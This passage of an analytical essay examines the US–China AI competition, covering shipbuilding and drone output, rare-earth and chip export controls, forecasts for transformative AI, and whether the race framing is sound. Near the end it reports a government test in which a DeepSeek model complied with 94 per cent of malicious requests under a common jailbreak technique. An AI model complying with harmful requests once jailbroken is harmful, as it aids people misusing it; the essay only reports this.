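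Most of that tonnage is tankers and cargo ships, and a yard that can build a tanker can't necessarily build a destroyer. But CSSC builds both, and the merchant ships help pay for its docks and workers. The Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in the Chinese navy in 2024, while the American navy had fewer than 300. American warships are larger on average, and the United States has 11 aircraft carriers to China's three.

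The gap in small drones is probably wider. In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters that the army bought about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. He put Russian and Ukrainian production at about four million a year each, and thought China could probably make more than twice that. Ukraine lost roughly 10,000 drones a month in 2023, by one British estimate. At that rate, 50,000 drones would last five months. In a short war each side would fight mostly with what it already had, but China's factories would matter more the longer the war lasted.

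Very few of these weapons need advanced AI. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and warns that the military could field new capabilities within weeks. Graylin also thinks that deploying AI quickly matters more than having the best model. Approving a model for classified American military work can take over 12 months, he writes, and the United States reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. If such delays are typical, a one-year lead in the laboratory could disappear before the armed forces could benefit from it.

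Scott Alexander argues the opposite in Astral Codex Ten. He writes that China's advantage in humanoids and drones would look much less impressive if American models reached superintelligence while Chinese ones were still approaching it. He may be right, but turning a superintelligent system's designs into weapons would still require factories.

### Cutting off a rival's supplies

American leverage comes from chips and the machines that make them, while China's comes largely from rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets and other products. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

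In April 2025, during a tariff war with Washington, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in magnets for electric cars and missiles. In October it added five more and claimed control over some goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compared these terms to Washington's controls on foreign-made products, and noted that Beijing had also signalled tighter reviews of exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses.

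The threat worked, at least for a time. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. The United States in turn suspended its port fees on Chinese ships and a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 November 2026 Beijing extended its pause, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to what it called appropriate levels, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

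China has similar power over other materials and parts. In 2024 it banned most exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony that could have military uses. It later suspended that ban, and the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, but a separate ban on such exports to American military users still stands, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone.

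The threat of Chinese export controls did not stop Washington from tightening its own, although Washington might have gone further without it. The newest American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The two leaders were friendly but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Five days later, Beijing extended its pause on the export ban on gallium and the other metals.

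### China's controls on its own technology

Beijing is now trying to build leverage from know-how as well as materials. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, and public consultation closed on 15 November.

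China's draft export restrictions would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for defence and critical infrastructure. Developers might need permission to export models with at least two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The draft also covers designs for some AI chips and memory.

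The proposal would exempt technology that is already public and still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Strict controls on models would give Beijing little leverage, because a foreign customer who loses a Chinese model can buy an American one. Chinese developers would also lose foreign sales, on which many of them depend.

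The solar controls could matter more. They cover technologies for making polysilicon and would make it harder for other countries to learn from China the way Chinese solar firms once learned from foreign ones.

### If very capable AI arrives soon, or late

The timing argument is that the current US lead in compute decides the contest if very capable AI arrives within a few years, but China's industrial scale has time to matter if it takes decades. The AI Futures Project expected the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, when the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would still be catching up. It concedes that China will be in a strong position if the rapid acceleration comes in the 2030s instead.

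In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at AI Futures Project, consider what happens if the race is long. AI chips lose nearly all their value within three years, so a country's useful compute at the end of 2032 would consist of chips from 2030 to 2032. They wonder whether the race therefore restarts every three years. China makes about 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year, compared with about 20 in the United States, and also leads in transformers and switchgear. They ask why China wouldn't win if AI becomes a huge construction project.

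Chip factories carry over from one generation to the next, even if the chips themselves may start afresh. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Huawei would catch up in under five years if that share doubled every year, and in about eight if it grew by half every year. Epoch AI expects the share to grow much more slowly than either rate before 2029, because of limits on memory supply. Nvidia can also afford to expand. Patel and Dean calculate that its 2025 earnings alone could pay for three years of TSMC's investment.

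The table combines these arguments with AI Futures Project's forecasts for Chinese lithography machines.

| When very capable AI arrives | Chinese chipmaking by then | Who gains on models |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | Mostly foreign lithography machines, scarce memory | The United States, unless China pools its chips |
| 2031–2037 | Perhaps seven-nanometre chips in volume on Chinese machines | Unclear, and sensitive to how well controls hold |
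| 2038 or later | Perhaps EUV chips in volume on Chinese machines | China, if it still builds faster |

Events in 2026 make the early dates harder to dismiss. In April Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws on its own. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. It is easier to check whether a bug is real than whether a chip factory is run well, so this progress may not carry over to everything that matters in the contest.

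Forecasts for advanced AI differ by enough years to change who gains from it. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, had by late 2025 moved his median estimate for AI that outperforms the best programmers to 2029. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea that AI would soon match people at almost everything, but that was before Mythos. Nobody can plan on one of these dates with confidence, and a government that commits all its resources to a 2028 arrival will gain little if transformative AI comes in 2036.

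### AI that speeds up chipmaking

Capable AI may help to design chips and to build and run factories, which challenges the timing argument's assumption that industry changes slowly while AI changes fast. Anthropic thinks this help favours the leader, because better models speed up research in semiconductors and materials and help to build the next models. A lead in compute would then become a lead in algorithms, and a lead in 2028 could last.

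AI could also help the country that is behind. Suppose China needs 12 years to go from its 2025 prototype to making chips in volume on its own EUV machines, with half of that time spent on design, simulation and software and half on building, installing and testing equipment. If AI made the desk work ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.6 years. With weaker AI that made it only five times faster, the total would be 7.2 years. The weaker AI would save 4.8 years, nearly as much as the 5.4 saved by the stronger one, because the physical work takes six years either way.

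These shares are guesses, but the reasoning holds whenever physical work is a large part of the delay. The country with more engineers, equipment makers and construction crews would then gain the most from AI of a given quality. The United States would keep its advantage mainly if AI improved itself through software alone, so quickly that it mattered little who could build factories. One reason to doubt this is that, in AI Futures Project's own model, even a thousandfold increase in research talent is limited by compute.

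### What Washington could do

People who expect very capable AI soon mostly want tighter export controls. Anthropic recommends action against chip smuggling, remote access through foreign data centres and the servicing of Chinese chipmakers' machines. It also wants Congress to make clear that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, and the government to promote American AI abroad. The November rule on rented chips covers part of what Anthropic recommends.

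AI Futures Project thinks that enforcement is the cheapest way to widen the lead. When the group wrote, the Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $200 million, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed another $57 million to improve enforcement. The group estimates that adding strict controls on chipmaking equipment could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s. Alexander also favors protecting American technical secrets and competing seriously in applications.

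Rebuilding industry makes more sense if AI takes longer to develop. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there more than four years later, so a factory that Washington subsidises now will hardly affect a race that ends in 2028. Labour would also be a constraint. A 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Abilene, Texas, employs over 5,000 construction workers. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would need about 417,000 workers, and the United States has 800,000 electricians.

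Makers of turbines and transformers hesitate to expand because their factories need decades of demand, and some nearly went bankrupt after a boom in the early 2000s. Patel and Dean think data-centre companies could solve this by paying more, because power is a small part of their costs. The same factories could supply the grid and other industries if demand for AI fell.

A third proposal is to pool industrial scale with allies. Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on China policy in the Biden administration, argue that only the combined output of the United States and its allies can match China's. This is already true in chips. Nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment warns that the American lead in data centres is fragile because grids and permits hold up construction at home. Building with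 allies would ease those limits, but Washington would have to treat them as partners while imposing tariffs on their goods and asking firms like ASML to give up sales to China.

The last option is to agree on limits. AI Futures Project, despite its interest in winning, says it would most like both countries to stop racing and develop AI under an international framework. Graylin would narrow export controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, and talk to Beijing about risks that both sides share. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve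 humans, Bessent says* (2026). These steps don't limit how powerful AI may become or let either side check what the other is doing.

Anthropic supports such talks but thinks they work best when the United States has a large lead, while Graylin thinks cooperation has to start without one. The 2026 agreements came during a trade truce, when Chinese models were only months behind, which fits Graylin's view somewhat better. But they are modest, and a treaty that made either country slow down would be far harder to get.

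### Whether there is a race at all

Some critics think Washington has misread the contest from the start. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American companies have used the threat of China to win contracts and fend off regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead.

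The critics also point out that the Chinese government's main AI plan doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The current five-year plan commits only to exploring paths towards general AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the Party sees AI as a tool for economic and social goals over the next five years.

This described Chinese policy well in 2025, but it may be going out of date. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Draft controls from October would treat the largest models as sensitive technology. Beijing has been worried by models such as Mythos, which could make cyberattacks much more powerful. These moves are consistent with the critics' warning that talk of a race could create one, and also with the simpler explanation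 that the models became more dangerous.

Gwern, a pseudonymous American writer, asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what the winner would do with a lead of a year or so. It could sabotage its rival's programme, offer to share the technology, or enjoy faster growth until the rival caught up. He thinks that enthusiasts for the race rarely choose one of these or explain why their government would go through with it. Graylin adds that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The question is hardest to answer for people who expect AI to arrive soon and the lead to be short. People who expect the lead to compound have an answer, but it depends on AI improving itself faster than others can copy it.

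A close race may also make AI less safe. Anthropic says that companies in such a race will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and that governments will hesitate to regulate. It therefore argues for a large American lead, and points to weak safety practices in China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

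A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down and test, and American companies also race one another. Alexander argues that American safety rules would not cause the country to lose its lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that competition has held back an international framework for safe AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.
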